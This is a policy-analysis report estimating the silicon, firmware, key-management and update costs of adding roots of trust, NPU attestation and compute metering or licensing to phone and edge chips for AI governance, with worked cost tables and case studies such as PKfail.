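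CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts Caliptra, doubled the design's two working memories from 128 KB each in version 1.0 to 256 KB each in version 2.0. Its integration guide puts version 2.0 at 0.49 mm² on an unnamed process that was advanced in April 2025, and memory takes up 65 per cent of that area. The figure predates layout and excludes the boot memory. Assuming again that circuits fill 70 per cent of the block and the rest is left for wiring, the block would take about 0.7 mm². The fuses and the noise source would add to that, since CHIPS Alliance places them in a wrapper around the core.

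Version 2.1 adds still more. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports 1.64 million logic gates in the complete subsystem, about 62 per cent of them in the cryptographic engines and the circuits that store and move keys. The engines now support signatures meant to withstand future quantum computers, and some of the key handling is for self-encrypting storage drives. A camera chip would not need the drive functions, but it might need the new signatures, because a camera can stay in use for ten years and a weakness in its signature scheme may be impossible to fix after sale.

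lowRISC has announced a version of OpenTitan for small chips. In lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), a press release of 25 August, the company describes Peppermint as a block for wearables, connected sensors and microcontrollers. It will handle secure boot, firmware updates and cryptography for the main chip, and sleep the rest of the time. Sleep matters in these products because OpenTitan's 2024 report estimates that Earl Grey draws 77 milliwatts when it is running, enough to drain a small battery within hours.

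The announcement gives no area for Peppermint. lowRISC planned the design work for the second half of 2026 and expected to finish software and verification in the first half of 2027. A chip maker would then have to integrate, test and manufacture the block, so chips with Peppermint are unlikely to sell in volume before 2028. If Peppermint takes up well below 1 mm², including sensors and fuses, the "unfeasible" verdict on small designs will no longer hold.

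Google's Open Se Cura project also targets small connected devices. *Open Se Cura* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a chip made on a 16 nm process with open-source design tools. The chip contains only parts of the project's security section, so its size would be of little use for estimating the area of a complete root of trust.

Commercial blocks are probably smaller, though their vendors usually give gate counts only to customers. Rambus, an American company that licenses chip designs, sells one called the RT-120 for sensors and other devices with little space or power. It has its own protected memory and engines for AES, SHA-2 and two kinds of public-key signature. OpenTitan has much the same functions, so any large reduction in area would have to come from smaller memories, slower engines or weaker protection against physical attack.

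Finished OpenTitan chips exist as separate parts. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks had begun shipping with an Earl Grey chip from the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. According to lowRISC, the chip designer Rivos has announced that it will use Darjeeling inside its server processors, and neither Nuvoton's nor Rivos's chip is sold on the open market.

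A separate security chip would leave a camera maker's main die unchanged, but it needs its own package, pads and space on the circuit board. It also connects to the main chip over exposed wires. SemiAnalysis notes that an integrated root of trust makes this connection much harder to spoof. That would matter more to a treaty inspector than to a laptop maker, because the party being inspected has access to the wires.

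### From square millimetres to cents

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing its price by that area gives the cost of one square millimetre, before losses. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, does not publish its prices. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated them with a cost model in *AI Chips* (2020):

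| TSMC process | Estimated wafer price | Cost per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $2,891 | 4.1 cents |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 5.6 cents |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 13 cents |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 24 cents |

These estimates are several years old, and TSMC has since raised many of its prices. Press reports have put a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000, or about 28 cents per mm². Large customers negotiate their own terms. In the examples below, a 30 per cent error in these prices would change the added cost of a security block by about 7 cents at most.

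The actual cost is higher because some chips fall off the wafer's round edge and others have defects:

cost of a working chip = wafer price ÷ (whole chips per wafer × share without a defect)

Adding a block raises a chip's cost because fewer chips fit on the wafer and each one is slightly more likely to have a defect. A common model gives the share of chips without defects as e^(−D × A), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The examples below assume one defect per 1,000 mm².

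A 10 mm² camera chip on a 28 or 22 nm process costs about 43 cents per working die if a wafer costs $2,891. Adding the 1.7 mm² OpenTitan block raises that to about 50 cents and uses 17 per cent more silicon, for a feature the buyer did not ask for. A microcontroller may have a die of only 4 mm², which the same block would enlarge by more than 40 per cent.

A high-end phone chip measures roughly 100 mm² and uses a process of 5 nm or newer. At the 5 nm price, a working die costs about $29, and each additional square millimetre costs about 34 cents, including edge losses and defects. A second root of trust the size of Caliptra 2.0, at 0.7 mm², would add about 24 cents. That is three times what the camera maker would pay, but a much smaller share of the die's cost, at less than 1 per cent.

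| Security block | Area | Share of a 10 mm² camera chip | Share of a 100 mm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic secure boot, 22 nm | 0.14 mm² | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Caliptra 2.0, advanced process | 0.7 mm² | 7% | 0.7% |
| OpenTitan as Ciani and colleagues built it, 22 nm | 1.7 mm² | 17% | 1.7% |

Some pairings in the table are unrealistic, because few makers of cheap camera chips pay for an advanced process, and no high-end phone chip uses 22 nm.

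Adding a security block could cost less on some small chips. A chip with many connections needs edges long enough to fit all its pads, which can make the die larger than its circuits require. A security block that fits in the unused middle adds almost nothing to the silicon cost. It is unclear how many edge chips have this spare room, and there is no saving if the designer has already filled it. Silicon is also only part of the cost the feature would add to a chip.

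### Why newer processes save little

Newer processes pack far more logic into the same area, but the root of trust benefits less because much of it is memory, fuses and analogue circuitry, which shrink more slowly than logic.

An SRAM cell normally stores one bit with six transistors, which must match each other closely or the cell will lose its value. Random manufacturing differences matter more as transistors shrink, so designers can't make the cell much smaller without making it unreliable. In TSMC's 16 nm process, a cell takes 0.074 square micrometres, according to *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) on hardware engineer Andrew Huang's blog, bunniestudios. At that size, the storage cells in Caliptra 2.0's two working memories would take 0.31 mm², not counting the circuits that read and write them. TSMC reduced the cell to 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm and kept that size in its main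 3 nm process, although logic became about 1.6 times as dense.

Fuses hardly benefit from smaller transistors, because burning one takes a strong current or a high voltage, and the transistors that deliver it must be large enough to withstand it. Tamper sensors have a similar limit because they must compare voltages precisely, and random mismatch between two transistors falls only with the square root of their area. Halving the error therefore takes four times the area. Few foundries offer flash memory on the same die as logic below about 28 nm, so a chip on a newer process has to keep its firmware in a separate flash chip and copy it into SRAM, much as Ciani and colleagues did.

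The processor shrinks with each generation, but it was never the expensive part. Huang, who advised a company on a security chip, recalls on bunniestudios that the area for an extra processor core at 22 nm was "basically a rounding error in cost". OpenTitan's bare core would cost about three-hundredths of a cent at 22 nm.

Suppose Caliptra 2.0's 0.49 mm² refers to a 5 nm process and a designer moves the block to 3 nm. The logic shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11 mm², but the memory stays at 0.32 mm², so the block gets only 13 per cent smaller. The wafer costs about 18 per cent more, so the silicon costs about 12 cents before losses on either process. A designer who wants a cheaper root of trust therefore has to leave things out, above all memory, rather than wait for the next process.

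## What would it add to attest and meter the neural processor itself?

A root of trust can verify the firmware that a chip loads at start-up, but a regulator who wants to limit AI computing also needs to know what the neural processor (NPU) does afterwards. Isolating an NPU and checking its programs took about 1 per cent more memory inside the NPU in one prototype, and no new silicon in two recent ones. A counter alone would cost less than a thousandth of a cent. Protecting the chip from an owner who physically attacks it is much harder. The most detailed design for this has not been built, and would take up 0.5 per cent of a data-centre chip but 40 per cent of a small edge chip.

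### Why shared memory makes the NPU harder to vouch for

A separate accelerator has its own memory and a narrow connection to the host computer, so its designers can make it attest to its own computation. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) gives each accelerator its own private key and a small set of instructions. The accelerator signs hashes of the network, the input, the output and the sequence of instructions it ran. Whoever checks the signature doesn't have to trust the host, because any change the host makes to these also changes a hash.

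An NPU inside an SoC shares main memory with the processor cores and the graphics block. The driver, which runs as part of the operating system, sets where in that memory the NPU looks for the network. An owner who controls the operating system could have the chip measure one network and then point the NPU at another, without changing the hash of the NPU's firmware. The chip must therefore either measure the driver too or contain hardware that stops the driver from interfering. Measuring the driver means trusting a lot of code. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the driver for Rockchip's NPU, with the parts of Linux it depends on, exceeds 60,000 lines.

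Chip makers also connect their NPUs to memory in different ways. Feng and colleagues describe NPUs that fetch data themselves, NPUs that rely on the system's data-transfer engine, and NPUs that go through a processor core. A check could go in a different place in each design, so a regulator could not simply prescribe one standard block for all three.

How much of this protection is needed depends on the rule. A regulator who wants to know which model a chip ran must be able to trust the driver, the memory and the program. A regulator who wants only the total number of operations needs to protect just the counter and the firmware that reads it. Researchers have mostly worked on the harder problem of identifying the model, because companies want to keep their models secret.

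### What isolation costs

Feng and colleagues' design, sNPU, adds registers to the NPU that check each data transfer against a list of permitted memory regions. It also labels every line of the NPU's internal memory as secure or ordinary, so that an ordinary program cannot read what a secure one left there. A flaw called LeftoverLocals exposed leftover data in this way in graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Finally, sNPU runs a small trusted program on the main processor that compares the hash of each secure task's code with the expected value before loading the task.

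The team tested sNPU on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire to try out a design. The simulated NPU had ten cores and a peak of about 5 trillion operations per second, close to Rockchip's. It ran six image and language networks with almost no loss of speed. The usual coarser protection lost 10 to 20 per cent because a unit looks up the address of every small packet of data, and the loss was greatest with the smallest lookup table. sNPU needed 1 per cent more memory than the unprotected NPU and negligible extra logic. One per cent of the ten cores' 2.5 MB would take roughly 0.016 mm² on a 16 nm process, and that silicon would cost about a tenth of a cent.

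This design does less than a regulator would want. Feng and colleagues don't consider physical attacks, and the trusted program checks only tasks declared secure, so an owner with something to hide would declare the task ordinary. A governance version would have to check every task, and the published speeds don't cover that case. They also exclude the time needed to copy tasks and decrypt models, which the team assumes happens in advance.

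GuardNN protects against an attacker who reads or alters the memory chips. It encrypts everything that leaves the accelerator and can check that data comes back unchanged. General-purpose schemes store a version number for every block of memory to stop an attacker from restoring an old block, and fetching these numbers takes time. Neural networks use memory so regularly that GuardNN can compute the numbers from a few counters on the chip. TNPU, a 2022 design from another group, uses the same regularity to avoid the tree of hashes that normally protects the version numbers. In Hua and colleagues' simulations, a general-purpose scheme slowed networks by 25 per cent on average, while GuardNN slowed one image-recognition network by 5 per cent. Their FPGA prototype, which encrypts data but doesn't check that it is unchanged, slowed networks by at most 3.1 per cent.

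Hua and colleagues estimate that the encryption engines would add 0.3 per cent to the area of Google's first TPU, a data-centre chip of 331 mm². The percentage would be different for small chips, because the number of engines depends on the speed of the memory rather than the size of the chip. With the 16 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth in Feng and colleagues' test, an edge chip would need about 130 engines, which would take up 0.4 mm² at 28 nm. This is 4 per cent of a 10 mm² camera chip and would cost just under 2 cents. The overhead was larger on the FPGA, where three engines and a small control processor added about 27 per cent to the accelerator's logic, partly because the slow clock meant more engines were needed. A regulator might do without encryption, since the main purpose of encryption is to keep the model secret.

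### Protected inference on existing phone chips

Wang and colleagues used TrustZone to protect language models on a board with Rockchip's RK3588, without adding hardware. They left the full NPU driver in the operating system, where it handles scheduling and power, and wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines for the trusted execution environment. For a protected job, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU, and the second driver switches it to secure mode and starts the job. The first word of an answer took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to appear, on average, than without protection, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then produced the rest of the answer 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. Some of the initial delay comes from decrypting the model, which a meter would not require.

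The small trusted driver would be a good place for a meter, because it is short enough to examine closely and no protected job starts without it. In Wang and colleagues' system, however, ordinary jobs bypass it. A regulator would need all NPU work to go through this driver, including routine tasks such as sharpening photographs.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small monitor, running at a higher privilege level than the operating system, to block the operating system's access to the NPU and selected memory while a protected model runs. On a board whose NPU performs 6 trillion operations per second, other applications kept 97.2 per cent of their normal performance. Wu and colleagues save time by switching the protection off when no protected model is running. A meter would have to keep it on, because an owner would use any unprotected period for unreported work.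 Wang and colleagues kept the same kind of memory protection on and found that applications in a standard benchmark ran 2 per cent slower on average and 9.8 per cent slower at worst.

Apple's secure mode for face data and the phone vendor's design that Feng and colleagues describe both take the NPU out of the ordinary operating system's control, so Wu and colleagues overstate when they write that existing mobile devices never do this. Neither system accounts for physical attacks. Most Android phones probably do leave the NPU under the operating system's control, so their makers would have to write and test new low-level software. All three phone designs come from one institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and their performance figures would be more convincing if another group had reproduced them.

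### Existing counters with protected reporting

The cheapest way to meter an NPU is to use measurements the chip already collects. O'Gara and colleagues list clock cycles, uses of the arithmetic units, memory traffic and energy among the quantities a meter could track, and modern graphics processors already track many of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report that found counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power on Nvidia's H100. To make the readings trustworthy, a designer would connect the counters directly to the root of trust and prevent the operating system from resetting them.

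A 64-bit counter for metering the neural processor needs perhaps 1,000 gate equivalents, which occupy only 0.0002 mm² at 22 nm and cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The designer has to choose what it counts. A counter that goes up by one for every operation would overflow in just over five days on a processor that performs 40 trillion operations per second, while one that counts clock cycles at 1 GHz would last almost 600 years. O'Gara and colleagues report an earlier argument by James Petrie that clock cycles are a good single measure because they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the operations used in training.

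However, clock cycles only measure how long the NPU was busy, and a busy NPU may do little arithmetic while it waits for data. Feng and colleagues found that most of the workloads they examined used less than half of the arithmetic capacity of a Google TPU core. For those workloads, multiplying cycles by peak speed would overstate the computation by more than a factor of two, and a cap based on that product would penalise inefficient software.

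Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest metering design and the weakest against a determined adversary, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but wants stronger designs for treaties. Phone owners fit neither case well. Most would never tamper with the counter, but if one person found a way to reset it in software, millions of others could download the tool.

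### Firmware that checks a usage licence

A meter that only reports relies on someone to act on the report. O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the chip slows down or stops once it has used up a licensed amount. The regulator signs each licence with a private key. The licence names one chip, so nobody can use it on another, and carries a serial number, so the chip can reject a licence it has already used. One scheme that Ansari cites would cut an unlicensed processor to 1 per cent of its speed. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

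On a chip that has a root of trust, licensing adds almost no silicon, because the same circuits or code that check a firmware signature can check a licence. On a chip without one, the maker must first add a root of trust, which occupies 0.5 to 2 mm². Most of the work is in firmware, and where the licence check goes depends on the chip. Rockchip's NPU runs no firmware of its own, so the check would have to go into a trusted driver like the one Wang and colleagues wrote. A licensing system also needs somebody to issue licences for as long as the devices last.

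In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) says the drawback of his earlier proposal for firmware licensing is that a single piece of firmware decides whether a chip can run at full speed. One well-timed voltage disturbance may let an unlicensed chip do so. Petrie still regards firmware as the fastest way to introduce an off-switch, since it uses security hardware that chips already contain.

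### Dedicated circuits

Petrie's newer design replaces the single check with thousands. He would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each in control of some simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right at a junction. A block works as follows:

- It generates a random number and sends it to the regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
- The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
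- The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
- Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the function it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Each block holds only the regulator's public key, so it contains no secret to steal.

The signature checker, at about 9,000 gates, makes up nearly all of a block. Using the standard four transistors per gate and adding a little extra logic, Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The table shows the same calculation for smaller chips.

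| Security blocks | Transistors | H100 (80 billion) | Phone chip (10 billion) | Edge chip (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 million | 0.5% | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 40 million | 0.05% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Recent flagship phone chips have closer to 20 billion transistors, which would halve the blocks' share. The blocks are a bigger burden on cheap camera chips than the last column suggests. A 10 mm² chip on a 22 nm process has room for only about 200 million transistors. Ten thousand blocks, with 30 per cent of the space left for wiring, would take up 29 mm², nearly three times the area of the whole chip. A hundred blocks would take up 0.29 mm² and add a little over a cent to the cost.

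With a hundred blocks instead of ten thousand, an attacker who edits the circuit has far fewer places to alter. The chip's designer also has fewer blocks to guard every route that data can take, and Petrie wants several on each route. Petrie points out that chips made on processes below 7 nm have features too fine for most of the ion-beam tools that engineers use to rewire a finished chip. Cheap chips, such as a camera chip made at 28 or 22 nm, lack this protection because their features are much larger.

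An attacker gains less by breaking the small chip. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, as many as 76 of Hailo's 26-trillion-operation accelerators. If each Hailo chip had a hundred blocks, unlocking the equivalent of one H100 would mean disabling up to 7,600 blocks, close to the 10,000 in the H100 itself. This comparison overstates the difficulty of unlocking the small chips, because each edit is easier at the older process and an attacker can repeat a working procedure on identical chips. Still, a hundred blocks per chip would deter somebody who needs thousands of chips far more than somebody who wants to unlock one.

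Phones pose a more practical obstacle. In Petrie's design, the usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. That is tolerable in a data centre, where accelerators run for weeks, but phones save battery by cutting power to the NPU whenever it is idle. A phone would need a new licence for every block each time it turned the NPU back on, unless the designer kept the blocks powered or stored their allowances elsewhere. Even with one licence per block per day, a billion phones with a hundred blocks each would need 100 billion licences a day.

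All of these sizes are design estimates. Petrie takes the signature checker and the random-number circuit from published designs, but he has not made a chip with security blocks in it. He thinks some blocks should also use signatures that withstand quantum computers, and those blocks would probably be larger. Ansari's review rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. It puts on-chip metering in the third category, "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering and another four years to deploy it widely. On that estimate, if work began in early 2027, metered chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Small edge-chip vendors would probably take longer.

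*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called a flexHEG, whose security processor can do more than count because it examines everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. Each security processor attaches a signed "receipt" for the computation behind an intermediate result, and the next one adds its own, so the final total covers a training run spread over many chips. At the time, Petrie and colleagues were building a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor.

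A flexHEG's sealed enclosure, with its sensors and battery, makes no sense around a $5 microcontroller. The interim report also mentions placing the security processor inside the accelerator chip. In a phone, that would amount to a root of trust with extra connections to the NPU. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would reduce performance.

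### What a trustworthy count needs besides a counter

An ordinary counter resets when the power goes off, so the chip has to save the total somewhere. If it uses an external flash chip, the owner can copy the contents, use the NPU for a month and then write the old contents back, which removes that month's use from the total. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy still decrypts correctly. Many phones' storage includes a small area that resists this kind of replay, but a camera with a cheap flash chip usually lacks one.

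Fuses are an alternative because burning them is irreversible. Petrie calculates that 2,000 would be enough to record daily licences for five years. If the same number recorded five years of an NPU's computation at full speed, each fuse would represent about 22 hours. If the chip burned each fuse at the end of that period, an owner could cut the power after 21 hours and leave that work unrecorded. Burning each fuse at the start prevents this, but the owner then loses up to 22 hours of allowance whenever the battery runs out. Petrie adds that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source that burns the fuses.

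The count also needs a rule for number formats. An NPU may multiply 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and a 16-bit operation takes more hardware than a 4-bit one. A meter could follow the export-control formula and multiply each operation by its bit length, so that a trillion 8-bit operations count as much as two trillion 4-bit ones. It would have to count each format separately, and its designers would have to decide whether to include multiplications by zero that the NPU skips. A meter based on clock cycles avoids these complications but gives the same reading for an hour of 4-bit work as for an hour of 16-bit work. Existing laws are a poor guide. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 floating-point operations, and a meter that took that wording literally would read zero on an NPU that only multiplies integers.

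A meter that covered only the NPU would miss much of the chip's AI work. Wang and colleagues found that, with an 8-billion-parameter language model, Rockchip's NPU reads a prompt 12.5 times as fast as the processor cores do. It generates the answer only 1.3 times as fast, because generation depends mainly on memory speed. An owner could avoid the meter by generating text on the processor cores, at about three-quarters of the NPU's speed. The owner could also use the graphics block, which already does most of the AI work on many of Nvidia's Jetson modules.

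Counters for the graphics block and the processor cores would add little silicon, but their readings would be harder to interpret because these units also run games and spreadsheets. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar data. Those tests took place in data centres where nobody was trying to hide it, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against deliberate evasion. A cap on the processor cores would be more drastic, because a phone that reached it could no longer make calls.

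Finally, the count has to reach the regulator. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring a firmware update every three months, with the security processor blocking any chip that has not installed it. Either rule would shut down a factory sensor that has no internet connection. A licence for a fixed amount of computation suits such devices better than one with an expiry date, because the chip needs no secure clock and a rarely used device can stay offline for years.

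The allowance must be large enough to last between service visits, which weakens the limit. A camera whose accelerator performs 26 trillion operations per second would need an allowance of about 8 × 10^20 operations to run at full speed for a year without contact. The yearly allowances of some 12,000 such cameras would add up to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, if the meter counted integer operations as equivalent.

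## What would firmware, keys and years of updates cost?

The circuits for governance features cost little, but a vendor also has to write firmware for them, give every chip its own key, guard the keys that sign the firmware, and fix flaws for as long as the devices are in use. Someone must also run servers that check the chips' reports. At published cloud prices, certificates would cost a phone maker about a tenth of a cent per chip, and renting a machine to guard a signing key would cost about $13,000 a year. Engineers' time would cost more. Keeping keys and updates in order also takes discipline, and several large computer makers have failed to do it.

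### Writing the firmware

Boot code in read-only memory is short, but nobody can correct it once the chip is made, so the vendor has to review it thoroughly beforehand. Using a free design such as OpenTitan does not remove this work. lowRISC warns that building a chip around OpenTitan takes "significant security expertise" as well as software specific to each vendor. lowRISC sells help with integration but lists no prices.

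If five engineers spent two years on the boot, attestation and metering code, at $200,000 a year each, the firmware would cost $2 million. The cost per chip would depend on how many chips were sold. The team size and salaries are assumptions, not figures from a vendor's budget. A phone-chip company that already has a root of trust might spend far less, and a small vendor starting from nothing might spend more.

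The best-known published estimate is of time rather than money. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate security into their chips in 18 months to four years, the same range Ansari's review cites for metering. The estimate covers only data-centre AI chips, and CNAS considered protection against physical tampering the main difficulty. It expected simple licensing firmware to reach exported chips sooner, through an update.

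These figures are a poor guide to low-end chips. A small camera-chip vendor has fewer security engineers than Nvidia, but it doesn't need some of the tamper-proofing that CNAS had in mind. Even for data-centre chips, O'Gara and colleagues list cost and lead time among the questions that need further investigation.

### A key for every chip

Remote attestation relies on an identity that has to be set up at the factory. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, this step also adds the secrets that the chip's defences need and a certificate for that identity. Ideally the chip generates its own private key, much as Apple's Secure Enclave generates its own secret.

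Makers of cheap smart-home products already do something similar. Matter, a standard that lets light bulbs, locks and other devices work with Apple's, Google's and Amazon's systems, requires a unique certificate in every device. According to *Matter DAC*, a product page from the certificate company SSL.com, manufacturers request each certificate over the internet during production and store it in the device, normally for life. The company gives prices only on request.

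Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a price of $400 a month to run a certificate authority, plus a fee per certificate. The fee is 75 cents each for the first 1,000 certificates in a month, 35 cents each for the next 9,000 and a tenth of a cent each after that.

| Chips per month | Monthly bill | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,150 | $1.15 |
| 10,000 | $4,300 | 43 cents |
| 1 million | $5,290 | 0.5 cents |

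At list prices for a general cloud service, the cost for a billion phones a year would be about $1.05 million, or a tenth of a cent per phone. This excludes the factory's equipment and staff, and the extra time each chip spends on the test machine.

Cheap chips can make this step harder. *Matter*, a guide from the certificate software vendor Keyfactor, covers microcontrollers whose random-number generators are too poor to create a key, factories without a stable internet connection, and device makers without expertise in certificates. If a chip can't create its own key, the factory has to create one and copy it in, and a dishonest contractor could keep a copy. A regulator then couldn't tell the real chip from software that imitates it.

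A device maker can add a separate key-storage chip instead. Applied EE's *Device Provisioning*, an online engineering guide, prices a common one at 50 cents to a dollar when bought in volume. That is 10 to 20 per cent of the price of a $5 microcontroller.

The firmware-signing key needs stronger protection than any single chip's key, because whoever has it can sign firmware for every chip that trusts it. Companies can keep such keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign on request but never release the key. AWS rents these modules by the hour with no upfront fee. When it launched a new version of the service, Barr gave a starting price of $1.45 an hour, or about $12,700 a year, though the rate may have changed. Even a small vendor could probably afford this, so equipment prices do not explain why many computer makers sold machines with unprotected keys.

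### PKfail

In July 2024, the security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a failure of secure boot on PCs, servers and other devices. In UEFI, the standard start-up firmware of these machines, a *platform key* controls the lists of signatures that secure boot accepts. Anyone with the private half of this key and access to the machine can change the lists and then run malicious code before the operating system loads, while secure boot still appears to be on.

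Computer makers often adapt firmware from a specialist company, such as American Megatrends (AMI). AMI's version included a test platform key so that engineers could try out secure boot during development, and AMI expected its customers to replace the key before selling their products. Many didn't, although the test keys' certificates had names such as "DO NOT TRUST". CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the firmware checked for such keys or stopped a product from shipping with one.

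Unrelated companies therefore sold machines with the same key, and one of the private keys became public. According to Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem*, someone who probably worked for a contract manufacturer posted firmware source code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in January 2023 (Binarly, 2025). The code included the private key in a file protected by a four-character password.

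Binarly then scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10 per cent contained an untrusted platform key, as did 8 per cent of the images from the latest four years. The scan found 22 such keys, and the list of affected devices has almost 900 entries. The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

Binarly also opened a free checking service. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports 791 affected images among 10,095 uploads, about 8 per cent. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload their firmware, but the share is close to that in Binarly's own collection. The affected machines included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The key from GitHub appeared in 230 images. Another 61 had a test key that a different firmware company, Insyde, created in 2011, and some of those images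 were for products still on sale.

Some makers have since corrected their firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test key on existing machines. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports no affected devices among that year's releases as of May 2025. Progress on older machines is harder to establish. Intel told CERT/CC that it no longer supported the products concerned, and CERT/CC's note, last revised in January 2025, lists the status of nine of the 15 vendors as unknown.

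A similar mistake in a governance chip could be permanent. A platform key is in rewritable memory, so an update can replace it, but the fingerprint of the key that secure boot starts from is usually in fuses. Intel's Boot Guard works this way, and Matrosov and Pagani describe three leaks of its private keys. In one, a ransomware gang attacked the computer maker MSI in 2023 and published four keys, which affected 116 MSI devices. Some firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked keys, because nobody can easily change the fuses in machines already sold. A designer can reserve fuses for spare keys, but the vendor must keep the spares safe too.

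Using more keys limits the damage from any one leak but gives a company more to protect. Matrosov and Pagani found six platform keys across all the Acer firmware they examined, while Lenovo used many more. Experienced chip designers also make basic errors. AMD protected updates to its processors' internal code with an example key printed in a public standard, which let Google's researchers forge updates.

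### Servers that check reports and issue licences

Nobody yet runs such servers for a regulator of phone or camera chips, so estimates have to come from comparable services. Let's Encrypt, run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issues free certificates that websites use to encrypt their traffic. A forum post about the *2024 ISRG Annual Report* put the staff at 27 when the service covered more than 500 million domain names. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service now issues ten million certificates on some days.

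Signing a usage licence is about the same work for a server as signing a certificate. One licence a year for each of a billion phones comes to 2.7 million a day, well within what Let's Encrypt handles. One licence a day for each phone would be 100 times the number of certificates Let's Encrypt signs on its busiest days, and the 100 billion licences a day for Petrie's security blocks would be 10,000 times that number.

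A regulator would also need to check that a chip's certificate is still valid. AWS charges 20 cents per 100,000 checks, so a billion phones that each reported daily would cost $730,000 a year. But AWS also charges 6 cents a month for every certificate that anyone checks, which would add $720 million a year. A regulator could avoid that fee by running its own system or publishing a list of cancelled certificates, so $730,000 is the better estimate.

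Deciding which firmware is acceptable may be the expensive part. Someone has to add every new version to the server's list of known firmware. Suppose 500 makers use one popular camera chip, and each sells four models that get three updates a year. The regulator would have to record 6,000 new versions a year for that chip alone. If a reviewer spent one day on each, the work would take about 27 people, as many as ISRG's entire staff. The regulator could instead accept whatever the makers declared, but a dishonest maker could then register firmware that under-reports computation. A better solution is for the chip vendor to supply a fixed lower layer of firmware that the chip measures separately, so the regulator only has to review that layer.

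### Patches for as long as the devices last

Connected devices can stay in use for a decade or more, and the chip maker NXP points out that replacing their keys and certificates over that time adds to the cost. Three engineers doing this work, at the $200,000 a year each assumed above, would cost a vendor $6 million over ten years. That is three times the assumed cost of writing the firmware, and it doesn't include the device makers' work.

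Microsoft's replacement of its secure-boot certificates illustrates the coordination involved. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that all Windows devices had carried the same certificates since Windows first supported secure boot. One of these, which authorises changes to the signature lists, expired on 24 June 2026. Microsoft had created a replacement by 2023, but each manufacturer had to approve it with its own platform key before existing machines would accept it. Edge (2025), in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, reports that at least one manufacturer had lost its private key.

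Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, had a similar problem with its virtual machines. It had deliberately discarded the machines' private platform key, so it had to write special firmware to install the new certificates. Canonical's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* adds that some physical devices had no update available. In June 2026, the company also had to pause the release of its updating tool because of faults on some machines.

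Where updates were available, most of them worked. Edge quotes the maintainer of a widely used Linux firmware service, who said about 98 per cent of updates to the certificate that authorises other changes succeeded. The failures were tolerable because UEFI firmware ignores expiry dates, so a PC with the old certificates still starts. Under Petrie and colleagues' idea of blocking any chip that misses a three-monthly update, the same failure rate would block 20 million of a billion phones at the first update.

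A patch also does little good if devices still accept the old version. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ESET found 11 start-up programs with known defects that still had valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could install one to bypass secure boot. A fuse counter would prevent this on a governance chip, as long as the vendor advanced it after each serious flaw.

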